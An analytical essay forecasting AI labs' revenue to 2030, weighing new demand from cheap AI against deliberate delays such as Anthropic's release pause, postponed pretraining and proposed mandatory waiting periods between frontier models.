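AI lab revenue could exceed the value of existing work, because cheap AI can create demand for work that nobody does today. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says: "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing." A small firm might commission software that it couldn't afford from human programmers. But customers will pay little for work that wasn't worth doing at the old price, so a lot of new use could bring in only modest revenue.

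These comparisons make the slower forecast more plausible than constant tripling, but they don't rule out tripling. The labs' combined revenue is already about a tenth of world software spending, and a forecaster who treated programming tools as a small, separate market would not have predicted the growth in 2026.

### Deliberate restraint

A lab can also slow its own growth by choosing not to sell its best models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei writes that Anthropic has done this, and that "at many points we have given up revenue" or much of a commercial lead for the sake of the company's mission. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on the latest case: "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause is to last until Anthropic improves the classifiers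 that detect misuse of its models, and Amodei calls such delays "costly". Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The same essay announced a separate delay to training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned, and may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this delay doesn't affect the models customers can already buy. It would therefore matter for revenue only once the next model was due to go on sale, whereas the release pause could reduce revenue soon.

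A single short delay makes little difference to a forecast for 2030. If revenue is tripling every year, a six-week delay to everything lowers revenue at any later date by about 12%. That would reduce the $8.5 trillion forecast to about $7.5 trillion. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because revenue from existing models would keep growing as their use spread. Postponing a training run could also free some chips to serve customers in the meantime.

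Repeated delays would matter much more. If the labs waited an extra six weeks twice a year, progress that now takes 52 weeks would take 64. Combined revenue would then triple every 64 weeks, which means multiplying by about 2.4 each year, and would reach $3.7 trillion in August 2030, less than half the original forecast. This assumes that all growth comes from new models, so it is probably the largest effect such delays would have.

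The effect of delaying a model release on industry revenue also depends on whether one lab waits or all of them do. If only Anthropic holds back, some customers will go to OpenAI or Google, and the industry's revenue may hardly change. Investors did not seem worried about Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One day's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

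Legislation could impose delays on every lab. Amodei proposes requiring a lab that develops a significantly more powerful model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of both delays using the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's 14-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of its research would continue. If the 60- to 90-day rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would postpone AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

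That kind of AI could also open the huge new market that constant tripling requires. If the rule delayed all the labs' revenue growth by the same amount, revenue on the tripling path would be 27–37% lower at any given date. The reduction would be much smaller on the slower curve, where revenue is growing only about 30% a year by August 2030.
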